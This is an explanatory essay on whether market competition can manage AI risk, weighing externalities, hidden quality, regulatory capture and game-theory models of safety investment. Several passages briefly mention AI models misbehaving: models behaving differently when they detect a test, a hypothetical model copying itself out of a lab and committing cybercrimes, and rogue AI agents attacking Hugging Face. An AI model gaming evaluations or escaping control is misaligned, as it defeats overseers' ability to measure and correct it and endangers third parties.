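# Can capitalism be relied on to manage AI risk? The case for and against market self-correction

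## What it would mean for markets to manage AI risk

The debate over capitalism and AI risk is about what will lead AI companies to make their technology safe. Most of these companies are private firms, and some people expect the usual commercial pressures (prices, profits, rivals and reputation) to manage the dangers, much as market economies have absorbed disruptive technologies before. Others expect competition to make the dangers worse, because a company that slows down to be careful may lose to one that does not.

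The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts advised on, covers scams and fake intimate images, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, unreliable products, AI systems that escape human control, and labour market upheaval. Developers can reduce many of these dangers through *safety investment*, meaning the money, computing power, staff and time they spend on making their AI less likely to do harm. Much of the debate is about whether markets will produce enough of this investment.

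### Spreading gains and containing dangers

People who trust markets to manage AI risk often argue that capitalism has worked out well for most people, so it will cope with AI too. This argument combines the claim that market economies come to benefit nearly everyone who lives in them with the claim that they keep hazardous technologies in check. A person can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second.

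Gains spread largely through buyers. A firm finds a cheaper way to make something, its rivals copy the method, the price falls, and customers keep the difference. None of those steps depends on what the product does to people who never bought it. Leaded petrol, for example, helped make motoring cheap for half a century, and ordinary households got cars, while the exhaust put lead into the lungs of everyone who lived near a road. Drivers had little reason to pay extra for unleaded fuel, since most of the lead went to other people. In the United States, it took federal rules, from the 1970s on, to remove lead from petrol. The reverse is also possible, since AI might never injure anybody and still send nearly all the new income to a small number of shareholders.

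They would be connected if whoever could prevent a harm profited from preventing it. This is sometimes true, but it can vary within an industry. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) used a mathematical model and found that competition generally pushes firms building products on top of a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Tsoy also found that the company supplying the language model may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it adds.

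A good record is strong evidence about frequent dangers but weak evidence about rare and huge ones. A defender of markets might argue that if people are better off on balance, the dangers cannot have been so bad, because large enough harms would have outweighed the gains. This is partly right about harms that have already happened, though a society can come out ahead and still have suffered damage that would have been cheap to prevent, as with the lead. The argument fails for rare, huge harms because they may not have happened yet. Suppose a technology carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruinous disaster each year. The chance of going two hundred years without a disaster would be about 82 percent (0.999^200), and people would see the technology's benefits throughout that time.

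### Two things "capitalism evolves" can mean

A restaurant that makes its diners ill soon has bad reviews and empty tables, so the owner cleans up the kitchen or goes out of business. That is *market self-correction*: prices, profits, reputation and competition reduce a harm, and nobody imposes a new rule. Now suppose that the same restaurant pours its used fat down the drain. The diners neither know nor mind, the food tastes as good as ever, and the blocked sewer is the whole street's problem. Many cities have dealt with this by requiring restaurants to fit grease traps. That is *correction by reform*, which reduces a harm by changing the rules that firms work under, through law, regulation, unions or public spending. (Cities usually inspect the kitchen as well, so even the food poisoning is not a pure case.)

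The idea that capitalism will adapt to the dangers of AI can support opposite policies, depending on why past dangers shrank. If they shrank because customers and competitors reacted, governments have some reason to leave AI companies alone. But if they shrank because legislators and unions changed what firms could get away with, the same history is a reason to write rules for AI.

Pressure from lawsuits can count as either self-correction or reform. It is self-correction when a company tests its product more carefully because it fears a suit under existing law, since nobody has imposed anything new, but it is reform when a legislature makes companies liable for a harm they could previously ignore. In practice, this distinction is hard to draw for AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that tort, contract and criminal law already apply to AI companies, but that how well these laws fit is uncertain,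 because a harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed it, or the user.

### Four kinds of AI risk

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks by how they arise: malicious use, malfunction, or "systemic" effects on work and human autonomy. For judging markets, it is more useful to sort risks by who bears the loss, because a loss affects a company through the market only when the person harmed, or someone who cares about them, can take their money elsewhere. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, separates accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt outsiders, and small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. Extending these distinctions to harms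 other than accidents gives four kinds of risk.

*Buyer-borne harm* is damage that an AI product does to the customer who pays for it. In one of Trout's examples, a firm uses another company's AI coding agent, a program that writes software with little supervision, and the agent introduces a bug that crashes a core platform. A minor case is a person following a chatbot's bad advice. In the economic models that Trout reviews, markets manage this kind of harm best. Customers will pay less for a product they expect to hurt them, so sellers can profit from making it safer even before anybody sues.

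*Third-party harm* is damage to identifiable people who neither made nor bought the product. For example, someone might use an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a woman who has never heard of the company. The user got what they wanted, and the victim can't take her business elsewhere because she was never a customer. An author whose copyrighted work a model reproduces is in a similar but milder position.

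*Shared catastrophe* is a disaster so large that it harms everyone, including the firm that caused it and its rivals. The usual example is an AI model that helps a novice make a pathogen, which then spreads around the world. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because company tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making such weapons. Since the developer's own staff and owners would be among the victims, they have some self-interested reason to be careful. But their own losses would be a tiny part of the total, and after such a disaster there may be no working market that lets customers switch to a more careful supplier.

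*Concentrated gains* can occur even when the product works well. AI makes the economy richer, but most people receive little of the increase. An insurer might replace its claims staff with AI that does the job faster and better. The policyholders are content, and the money that paid the staff's wages goes to the insurer's shareholders and the AI's owners. If this happened across most office work, the claim that markets spread gains would be false, even if the claim that they contain dangers were true.

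A single event can fall under more than one heading. If the buggy platform belongs to an airline, the airline suffers buyer-borne harm and its stranded passengers suffer third-party harm. Trout imagines a model that copies itself out of a laboratory during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. That is large-scale third-party harm, and it would become a shared catastrophe only if nobody could shut the model down.

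### Externalities, public goods and hidden quality

Market self-correction tends to fail when a transaction creates what economists call an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a firm whose AI draws a false conclusion about somebody. The firm loses nothing, and the person may never find out why things went badly. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the environmental damage from running AI systems, and misinformation, which AI makes cheap to produce and which degrades the information everyone relies on. Bengio and colleagues expect private incentives to be weakest where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, as many of AI's potential harms are.

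A *public good* is something that people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others. Safety research is often a public good. If one developer publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, every rival can adopt it. The developer pays the whole cost of the research but receives only a fraction of the benefit, and Trout gives such spillovers as one reason to expect too little safety research. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) also treats a society's ability to check what AI produces as a public good. A person who stops practising a skill because AI can do the work saves effort, but also slightly reduces the number of people who could catch the AI's mistakes. That reduction does the person almost no harm, so it hardly affects the decision.

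*Hidden quality* means that buyers cannot see how safe a product is. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to show how hidden quality can drive out good products. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer a middling price for both, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and bad cars come to dominate the market. A business choosing between two AI models has a similar problem, because developers keep private much of what they know about problems in training and results on internal tests. Published scores only partly make up for this. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the unadjusted ones on standard tests. Used-car sellers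 at least knew what they were selling, but an AI developer may not know how safe its own product is, because some models now behave differently when they can tell that they are in a test. Audits and certificates can help buyers if they are hard to fake, but auditors have to rely on the same imperfect tests.

### The industry in December 2026

The leading *frontier developers*, companies that build the most capable AI models, are the American firms Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Their order depends on the measure used. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its capabilities index in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next. In mid-November, on a site where users vote without knowing which model they are judging, Google held the first three places, Meta came fourth and Anthropic's newest entry came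 seventh, according to IT之家's weekly ranking report, *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The Chinese competitors include Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent and DeepSeek. Some companies publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and these are not far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind a Claude model, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, estimated an average lag of four months in early 2026. These figures exclude models the leading companies have not released, and they depend on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions, the gap on it widened from 3 points to 12. Even so, Kimi is a serious commercial rival. Willison (2026), in *Introducing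 Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot was charging half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which then topped the Artificial Analysis ranking.

Companies are spending very large sums on AI. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will probably put more than $720 billion into capital projects in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years ago. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion over the next five years. Anthropic alone has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to the prospectus for its share offering (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). That is about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, when it took in $11.6 billion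 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years, but a company with such commitments needs its sales to keep growing, and delaying a release is expensive. The competitors also have financial ties to one another: Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, have invested in it, buy its models, and sell AI products that compete with them.

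## The optimistic view: capitalism adapts, and its gains reach almost everyone

Optimists see the spending and rivalry among AI companies as grounds for confidence. To outsell each other, companies have to make things people want and can afford. Optimists believe this competition has turned one feared technology after another into an ordinary part of life.

### Andreessen's argument

The best-known early statement is Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies. He considers five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects all but the last.

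On inequality, Andreessen argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, up to all 8 billion of us. His example is Tesla, which sold an expensive sports car, used the money to build a more affordable car, and then did the same again. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, became the richest man in the world this way, and would have been poorer if he had sold only to the rich. Greed should likewise lead AI companies to cut their prices until everyone can afford the product. Andreessen expects customers to keep most of the value, provided the companies "have to function in a free market", because a company that overcharges will lose customers to one that doesn't.

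He applies similar reasoning to jobs. Cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, which somebody has to make, and workers with better tools are worth more to employers. He points out that by late 2019, after two decades of alarm about outsourcing and automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. The economist Tyler Cowen is more cautious and expects the main difficulty to be adjusting to a new reality, not mass unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*).

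Andreessen's remaining premise is that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off what he calls a moral panic, and people adapted to all of them. He grants that many technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic can start from a legitimate concern, but thinks that panic makes serious problems harder to deal with. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, similarly traces calls for a permanent ban on "superintelligence" to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with market capitalism. That may explain why some people worry, but it doesn't bear on whether they are wrong.

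Andreessen does accept the danger of misuse, but very little of his answer to it is market self-correction. He says that nearly every bad thing a person might do with AI is already a crime, that the authorities should prevent or prosecute those crimes, and that defenders can use AI too, for example to protect computer networks or detect biological attacks. If somebody finds a harmful use that is still legal, he says "we ban that use", which is correction by reform. He uses prices and profits to explain why everyone will get AI, but relies on criminal law and organised defence to contain misuse.

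### Cowen's version: ordinary competition at higher stakes

In 2023, Andreessen dismissed the more exotic dangers of AI by comparing it to a toaster, which has no goals and will never come alive. That is harder to do now. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026), an economist who is optimistic about AI, mentions almost in passing the "rogue AI" agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Recent optimists tend to accept that AI systems misbehave and argue that a competitive society can cope.

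Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, describes the heads of the AI companies as rivals who each believe the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. He thinks they are sincere about safety, which others doubt, but "all the more sincerely worried" about losing the race. As evidence, he notes that the race to buy computing power has intensified despite all the talk of a pause. He sees competition and ego at work, is reminded of Adam Smith, and calls it "standard stuff, just at much higher stakes than usual". He wants all the leading companies, including Meta and Google, to finish roughly tied for first in a market that stays highly competitive.

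A tie between AI companies would help with some dangers. No single company could dictate terms to its customers or to a government, and a buyer who distrusted one model could switch to another. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in a post that appears in *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) that the companies were already roughly tied. He noted that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible if one model could improve itself and leave the rest behind. The scores of released models were still close in late 2026. But a tie does little to stop someone from making a pathogen with the help of any one of these models. That person can try several companies' models, and the outcome may depend on the least careful company. Cowen's post doesn't cover this problem, because it is about why executives behave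 as they do.

Cowen's account of the companies' motives is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's argument about inequality. Andreessen assumes that the owners of AI want to sell it, whereas Cowen thinks they want to win, and then to have "an immense ability to achieve ends before the others do". A carmaker has to sell its cars to make money, but a company whose AI could design drugs or run businesses might earn more by using it than by renting it out. If so, self-interest would no longer guarantee that everyone gets the best version. Competition might still force the companies to sell, so optimists have a further reason to care about the tie.

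Cowen does not think a financial crash would change much. In a column for The Free Press in the summer of 2026, he recalled that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst. He expects the pace of AI to depend more on the technology itself than on economic conditions.

### How much of the gains buyers have kept

Good evidence supports the claim that gains spread. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology goes to the firms that introduce it. When an innovation lowers the cost of making something, any part of the saving the innovator keeps appears as profit above the normal return on capital, and the rest reaches buyers as lower prices. Using data on productivity and profits for American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about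 2.2 percent of the total value.

The estimate is low because innovators keep only a small share of the gains at first, and rivals soon copy them. Suppose a new process cuts the cost of a product from $100 to $90. On Nordhaus's figures, the innovator at first keeps about 7 percent of the saving, or 70 cents, and the price falls by the other $9.30. As rivals copy the process, the innovator's 70 cents shrinks by about a fifth every year, to less than 10 cents after a decade. The innovator's average share over the life of the innovation, with later years counting for less, is roughly 2 percent. The rate of imitation is uncertain, but it doesn't affect the conclusion much, because the share would stay at 7 percent even if rivals never caught up.

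Nordhaus's 2 percent figure is an average over a whole economy, and particular companies can capture a far larger share. Even 2 percent of an enormous gain would make a few people very rich. Nordhaus also treated buyers as one group, so his figure doesn't show how the other 98 percent was divided between rich and poor.

The poverty record bears on that last point. *Inequality Among World Citizens* (2002), by François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, estimated that 84 percent of the world's people lived on less than about a dollar a day in 1820, after adjusting for prices, and 24 percent in 1992. The early figures are rough because few countries kept usable records, but no plausible correction would remove a fall of that size. The World Bank now sets the extreme poverty line at $3 a day in 2021 prices. By that standard, about 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990 and about 800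 million in 2025, although the world's population had grown by half. Markets and governments both played a large part in this, and how to divide the credit between them is a separate dispute.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost for AI to reach a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later. Competitors also catch up quickly. By late 2024, sixteen laboratories had beaten the original GPT-4, which had almost no rivals little more than a year earlier.

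Users seem to get much more value from AI than they pay for. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that in mid-2025 AI created roughly $14 of value for consumers for every dollar the companies took in. They measured this value by how much money users would accept to give AI up. Investors funded part of it by covering the losses of companies that gave much of their product away. Prices could rise when investors want a return, although a company that raised them sharply would have to compete with free models that are nearly as good.

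### Why optimists expect regulators to do worse

Few optimists think that markets handle danger perfectly. They have a companion argument, that governments would handle it worse.

In *Half the public wants to pause AI*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Ibrahim (2026) discussed a poll in six Western countries in which between 45 and 51 percent of respondents favoured pausing the development of more advanced AI. She asked why anyone should expect regulators to measure catastrophic risk better than the AI companies, which struggle to do it themselves. It is a fair question, but the same ignorance is a problem for markets, since a company can't weigh a risk against its profits if it has no idea how large the risk is. This uncertainty is a reason to distrust any precise rule, but not a reason to expect prices to manage the risk.

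Optimists also point to regulators' incentives. The economist James Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that giving agencies more capacity, including their own AI, may produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions unless somebody holds the agencies accountable for results. Worse, an industry may gain control of the agency that oversees it, which political scientists call *regulatory capture*. The columnist Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in forty years never let a new airline into the main American long-distance market. This example is better evidence about rules on who may compete than about safety rules, because a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, was responsible for safe flying. When Congress abolished the board's controls on fares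 and routes, it kept the safety rules, and flying continued to get safer.

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how captured rules come about, "Baptists and bootleggers", in a 1983 article. Some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, which the bootleggers had a financial reason to support. Yandle argued that rules are more likely to pass and survive when they have both kinds of supporter, and that the people with money at stake will take more interest in the details.

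Andreessen believes this is happening with AI. He thinks sincere people who fear the technology provide cover for companies that want protection from new competitors. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks are now much larger. This suggests that the law failed to shrink the banks, or even helped them grow. The law may still have made them safer, since large American banks now hold far more capital to absorb losses than they did in 2008. Under Yandle's theory, a law can benefit established companies and still achieve its public purpose. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur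 coal wanted to keep their customers. The air got cleaner, but at a higher cost than necessary.

Critics of the AI companies disagree about how well capture theory fits them. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the big firms have no need to capture the rules because they created them. Cowen rejects the standard capture story because he thinks these companies mainly want to win in the market. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, shares the worry about capture but concludes that the government should write the rules itself rather than leave the job to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legal scholars Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon, in an abstract featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026), argue that classic theories of capture encouraged approaches to regulation that let the big technology companies grow, and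 that governments now depend on those companies for information and infrastructure. If they are right, leaving an industry alone can also lead to capture.

According to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026), Cowen also wrote in October that AI could stay lightly regulated for now, because much of the American economy ends up overregulated and overregulation will have "decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". He offered no data for this. Even if his forecast is right, overregulation later would not undo any permanent harm that light regulation allowed in the meantime.

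### From gains to dangers

The figures on who gained don't measure whether markets contain dangers. Nordhaus worked from productivity and profits, which don't include harm to outsiders. In the 1950s, his method would have counted cheap driving as a gain and missed the harm from lead in the air. A technology could do more damage to everyone else than its benefits were worth to buyers, and his method could still show 98 percent of the benefits going to buyers. The $14 figure has the same gap, since it includes the enjoyment of someone who makes fake nude pictures with AI but not the harm to the woman in them.

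Low prices and wide access can make some dangers worse. Suppose the AI work needed to plan a serious attack costs $10,000 today. If the price falls 13-fold a year, it will cost about $770 next year and about $60 the year after. The same fall in prices that puts a tutor in every home also lets many more people afford this work. Andreessen replies that defenders get the same discount. That is plausible for software, where AI can find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, but less reassuring for biology, where a vaccine still has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution however cheaply an AI can design it.

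The history of false alarms has a selection problem. Andreessen relies on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old warnings about new technology, and people prefer to collect the warnings that turned out to be silly. Other warnings were right. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that it would be in almost universal use before the public noticed. American regulators began to remove it about fifty years later. People did eventually adapt, but an optimist who uses the past as a guide has to count the damage done in the meantime. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, expects us to get used to AI as people between 1870 and 1970 got used to railways, factories, oil and industrialised warfare. He is describing how a technology becomes central to public life, but his list includes things that went on killing people after the public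 had got used to them.

A good record is even weaker evidence about disasters that would leave no survivors. Anyone who studies the history of technology will find that humanity has survived every technology so far, whether the risk was tiny or very large.

To judge the risk of such disasters, we have to look at how a technology works and what it could do. Lighting, cars, radio and the early internet could not have killed everyone even if every company involved had been reckless. The closest precedents are nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and governments did not leave either to an open market. Much of the disagreement is about whether the harm advanced AI could do is closer to that of radio or that of an engineered pathogen.

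Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that Cowen has also tried to settle the matter by challenging people who fear AI to make predictions that one could invest on. Yglesias replies that the investment advice he has had from such people is mostly bullish, and that the advice to "buy Nvidia", which makes AI chips, paid off well. High share prices are compatible with a serious risk of catastrophe, because someone who expects AI to become both powerful and dangerous should expect AI companies to be worth a lot until things go wrong, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

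### The optimists' best reply

An optimist can concede all this and argue that gains make people safer by giving them the means to deal with danger. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that nobody can foresee most hazards, so heavy spending to prevent the ones a society imagines leaves it poorer when an unexpected one arrives. Experiment and growth give it more knowledge, money and equipment to respond with. There is good evidence for this. Average yearly deaths from natural disasters have fallen by roughly nine-tenths since the 1920s, even though the population has grown about fourfold, largely because richer countries have better buildings, forecasts, transport and food supplies. When covid arrived, companies that had spent years on mRNA technology for other purposes had a vaccine ready within a year, helped by a good deal of public money.

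This supplies the link between gains and dangers that Andreessen's essay lacks. It also means that caution has victims of its own, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to discover. Gans argues along similar lines against the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wants to confine AI to safe domains. Gans worries that such walls would stop discovery and leave experiments in the hands of a few, and he would rather deal with the risks after they appear. He is optimistic because we have learned to manage people "with all their distortions". (He admits to a bias, since strict rules would probably have kept his own start-up from existing.)

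We manage people largely with courts, police, licences and locked doors, so the comparison supports correction by reform at least as much as it supports leaving companies alone. People are also easier to manage because a human wrongdoer can only be in one place, whereas anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of an AI agent. Wildavsky's argument is persuasive for scams, faulty products and most cyberattacks, but resilience requires survivors and time to respond. For a shared catastrophe, the argument works only if the early stages are slow or mild enough for people to notice and react. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) does expect much of the economy to adopt AI slowly.

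Some opponents of regulation would accept the gamble even without that assurance. Ben Thompson's newsletter *Stratechery*, quoted in Reece (2026), finds the idea of a national or global regime for regulating intelligence so off-putting that it would rather "roll the dice" on humans working things out: "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." This is a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and it doesn't require believing that markets will keep anyone safe. But the gamble is an externality, because its result also affects people who would refuse to take it.

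## The view that competition can reward safety

One argument for markets is that a company can make money by being safer than its rivals. This is more direct than the argument that growing richer may help people cope with accidents, because greater wealth gives no company a reason to prevent them.

Business customers are the most obvious source of that money. AI developers sell much of what they make to other companies, which build it into their own products. When one of those products goes wrong, the company that sold it may lose business or have to pay a fine, so it should be willing to pay more for AI that causes fewer accidents. A safe developer may also find it easier to hire, because the few people who can build frontier models can choose among employers, and some of them don't want to work somewhere careless. And a developer with hundreds of millions of users has a reputation to lose.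 These pressures count as market self-correction because none of them requires a new rule, though how much buyers have rewarded safety in practice is a separate question.

### When accidents cost the seller money

Tsoy modelled how far the first of these motives goes. In the model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation would suffer.

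The provider first decides how much safety training to give the language model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee for using it. Next, the agencies decide how much extra safety training to do with their own data, and finally they choose how much to sell. Everyone maximises profit at each stage and can foresee how the others will respond.

Safety training here means collecting examples and training the AI on them. Tsoy takes an agency's cost per sale to be a + b/N^β, where N is the amount of safety data, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the accident cost that training can remove, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that cost. If β is 0.5, an agency has to quadruple its data to halve the removable cost. Eventually the next example costs more than it saves, and the agency stops collecting them. The agency's own examples are more useful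 than the provider's because they come from its own business. For instance, 10,000 of the provider's examples might be worth only 100 of the agency's.

An agency with lower costs can also take customers from its rivals. With two firms, Tsoy's formula for the first firm's sales, per unit of market size, is

q₁ = (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ))

where c₁ and c₂ are the two firms' costs per sale, including any fee they pay each time they use the AI. The *substitutability* γ runs from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones. The firm's profit is q₁², before it pays for safety work or any flat fee.

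Suppose that γ is 0.8 and both firms start with costs of 0.5. Safety work can cut a firm's cost to 0.45. The profits are then:

| Who does the safety work | First firm | Second firm | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0319 | 0.0319 | 0.0638 |
| Only the first | 0.0434 | 0.0278 | 0.0712 |
| Both | 0.0386 | 0.0386 | 0.0772 |

If only the first firm does the work, it gains 0.0115. But its rival loses 0.0041, so the industry gains only 0.0074.

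Now suppose the work costs each firm 0.009. Two firms that pooled their profits wouldn't do it, because they would gain less than they spent. Acting separately, each firm does the work whatever the other does, since it gains 0.0115 if its rival hasn't done it and 0.0108 if its rival has. Both end up with 0.0296 after paying for it, which is less than the 0.0319 they started with. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Here it leads rivals to do more safety work, although people often use it to explain why rivals neglect safety. Customers benefit because the price falls from about 0.68 to 0.65, and they gain more than the firms lose.

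Tsoy shows that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. It is less clear whether they invest enough. If we judge their investment by industry profits plus customers' gains from the products, two competing firms still invest too little, while three close competitors can invest too much. This standard leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents, so the three firms' investment may not be excessive once that harm is counted.

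Tsoy compares what firms do when they compete with what the same firms would do if they coordinated. This comparison does not show that more competition always means more safety. Adding competitors shrinks each firm's sales, so each has less to gain from cutting its costs. With γ at 0.8 and β at 1, Tsoy's formula implies that each of ten firms would aim for about 38 percent less safety data than each of two firms would.

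The result also depends on accidents costing the firm money, through fines or damage to its reputation. If β is 1 and the firm bears only a quarter of the avoidable damage, it will aim for half as much safety data as it would if it bore all of it. If it bears none, it has no reason to collect any. The model is therefore a good guide to harm to buyers, but it applies to third-party harm only when the victims can make the firm lose money.

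### Why the provider may do too little

Tsoy assumes that the provider loses nothing directly when an agency's chatbot goes wrong. The provider profits from safety only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer product, and the agencies keep part of the benefit.

Suppose an extra round of training by the provider would save each of five agencies $2 million of safety work, or $10 million in total. If the provider and the agencies bargain as equals over a flat fee, the provider gets half of the saving, or $5 million. It will do the training at a cost of $4 million but not at $6 million, even though $6 million is still less than the total saving. The agencies would together be willing to cover the difference, but each bargains alone, and only after the provider has paid for the training. The provider's share is smaller still if it charges by use, because a usage fee raises the agencies'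 costs and reduces their sales.

Some of this shortfall does no harm to safety, because as long as the agencies do some training of their own, they make up whatever the provider leaves out, though at greater expense. But customers can only fix problems in their own chatbots. A travel agency can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't stop another customer from using the same language model to design a pathogen, and it has no commercial reason to try. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more data can reduce.

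The model also has little to do with rivalry between frontier developers, which is what most people are arguing about. Tsoy sketches a version with several providers and concludes that competition lowers their fees without changing how much they invest in safety, as long as customers can't switch too easily. Customers who instead use a free open-weight model generally get less safety training in total, because they lose the provider's contribution. So even where competition makes travel agencies careful, it may not make the company that supplies their AI careful.

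### Partners and newcomers

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts that AI for a particular use. The two companies work in turn on the same product and share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety. Customers therefore pay for safety, yet the companies still provide less of it than would be best for both of them.

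In the simplest example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of its effort. If the developer and the specialist split the revenue evenly, each contributes 0.25, the product's safety is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. If each contributed 0.5 instead, safety would double to 1 and each would earn 0.25. A promise to do this isn't enough, because each company pays the full cost of its own effort but receives only half of the revenue. Once the developer has contributed 0.5, the specialist earns more by contributing only 0.25.

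The travel agencies spend more than is best for them jointly because each can take sales from the other. The developer and the specialist spend too little because each one's work also makes money for the other. A rule that sets minimum spending for both the developer and the specialist solves this problem, and they would be willing to pay for it. AI companies therefore have a legitimate commercial reason to ask for regulation, besides any wish to keep out competitors.

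However, a weak rule that applies only to the specialist can reduce safety. Suppose that a regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the specialist alone. The developer can then contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist has to make up the shortfall. Safety falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls almost to zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, some weak rule of this kind will backfire whenever the two companies share revenue. Tsoy's model doesn't produce this effect, which Tsoy attributes to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and competition. Neither model is a strong enough basis for opposing a particular law.

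Reputation has a different weakness because it restrains some companies more than others. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers a new company trying to enter the market for language models. An established company has to give up some performance for safety, because the public and regulators will punish it for bad behaviour. A newcomer with few users attracts less attention and can put more of its training into performance. Users then choose whichever AI performs best. Tsoy leaves out this trade-off between safety and performance by assuming that extra safety data never makes the AI less useful.

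Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the newcomer can match the established company's performance with limited data, even if the established company has unlimited data. When both have limited data, the newcomer often doesn't have to increase its data as quickly. In one range of an example based on real language models, when the established company increases its data 16-fold, the newcomer has to increase its own only about 8-fold. This makes the market more competitive but less safe, which they call "a race to the bottom for safety". They don't consider whether the newcomer survives in the long run. If it grows, it will presumably attract the same scrutiny as the established company, but by then another newcomer may have entered the market.

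### The race to the top

If customers and reputation don't put enough pressure on frontier developers to improve safety, the example of a more careful rival might. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that his company had tried to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a *race to the top*, in which rivals each raise safety because customers, staff or the public reward it. In a *race to the bottom*, rivals each cut safety for fear of losing to others who cut it. Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but sees the race to the top as a powerful way to counteract it.

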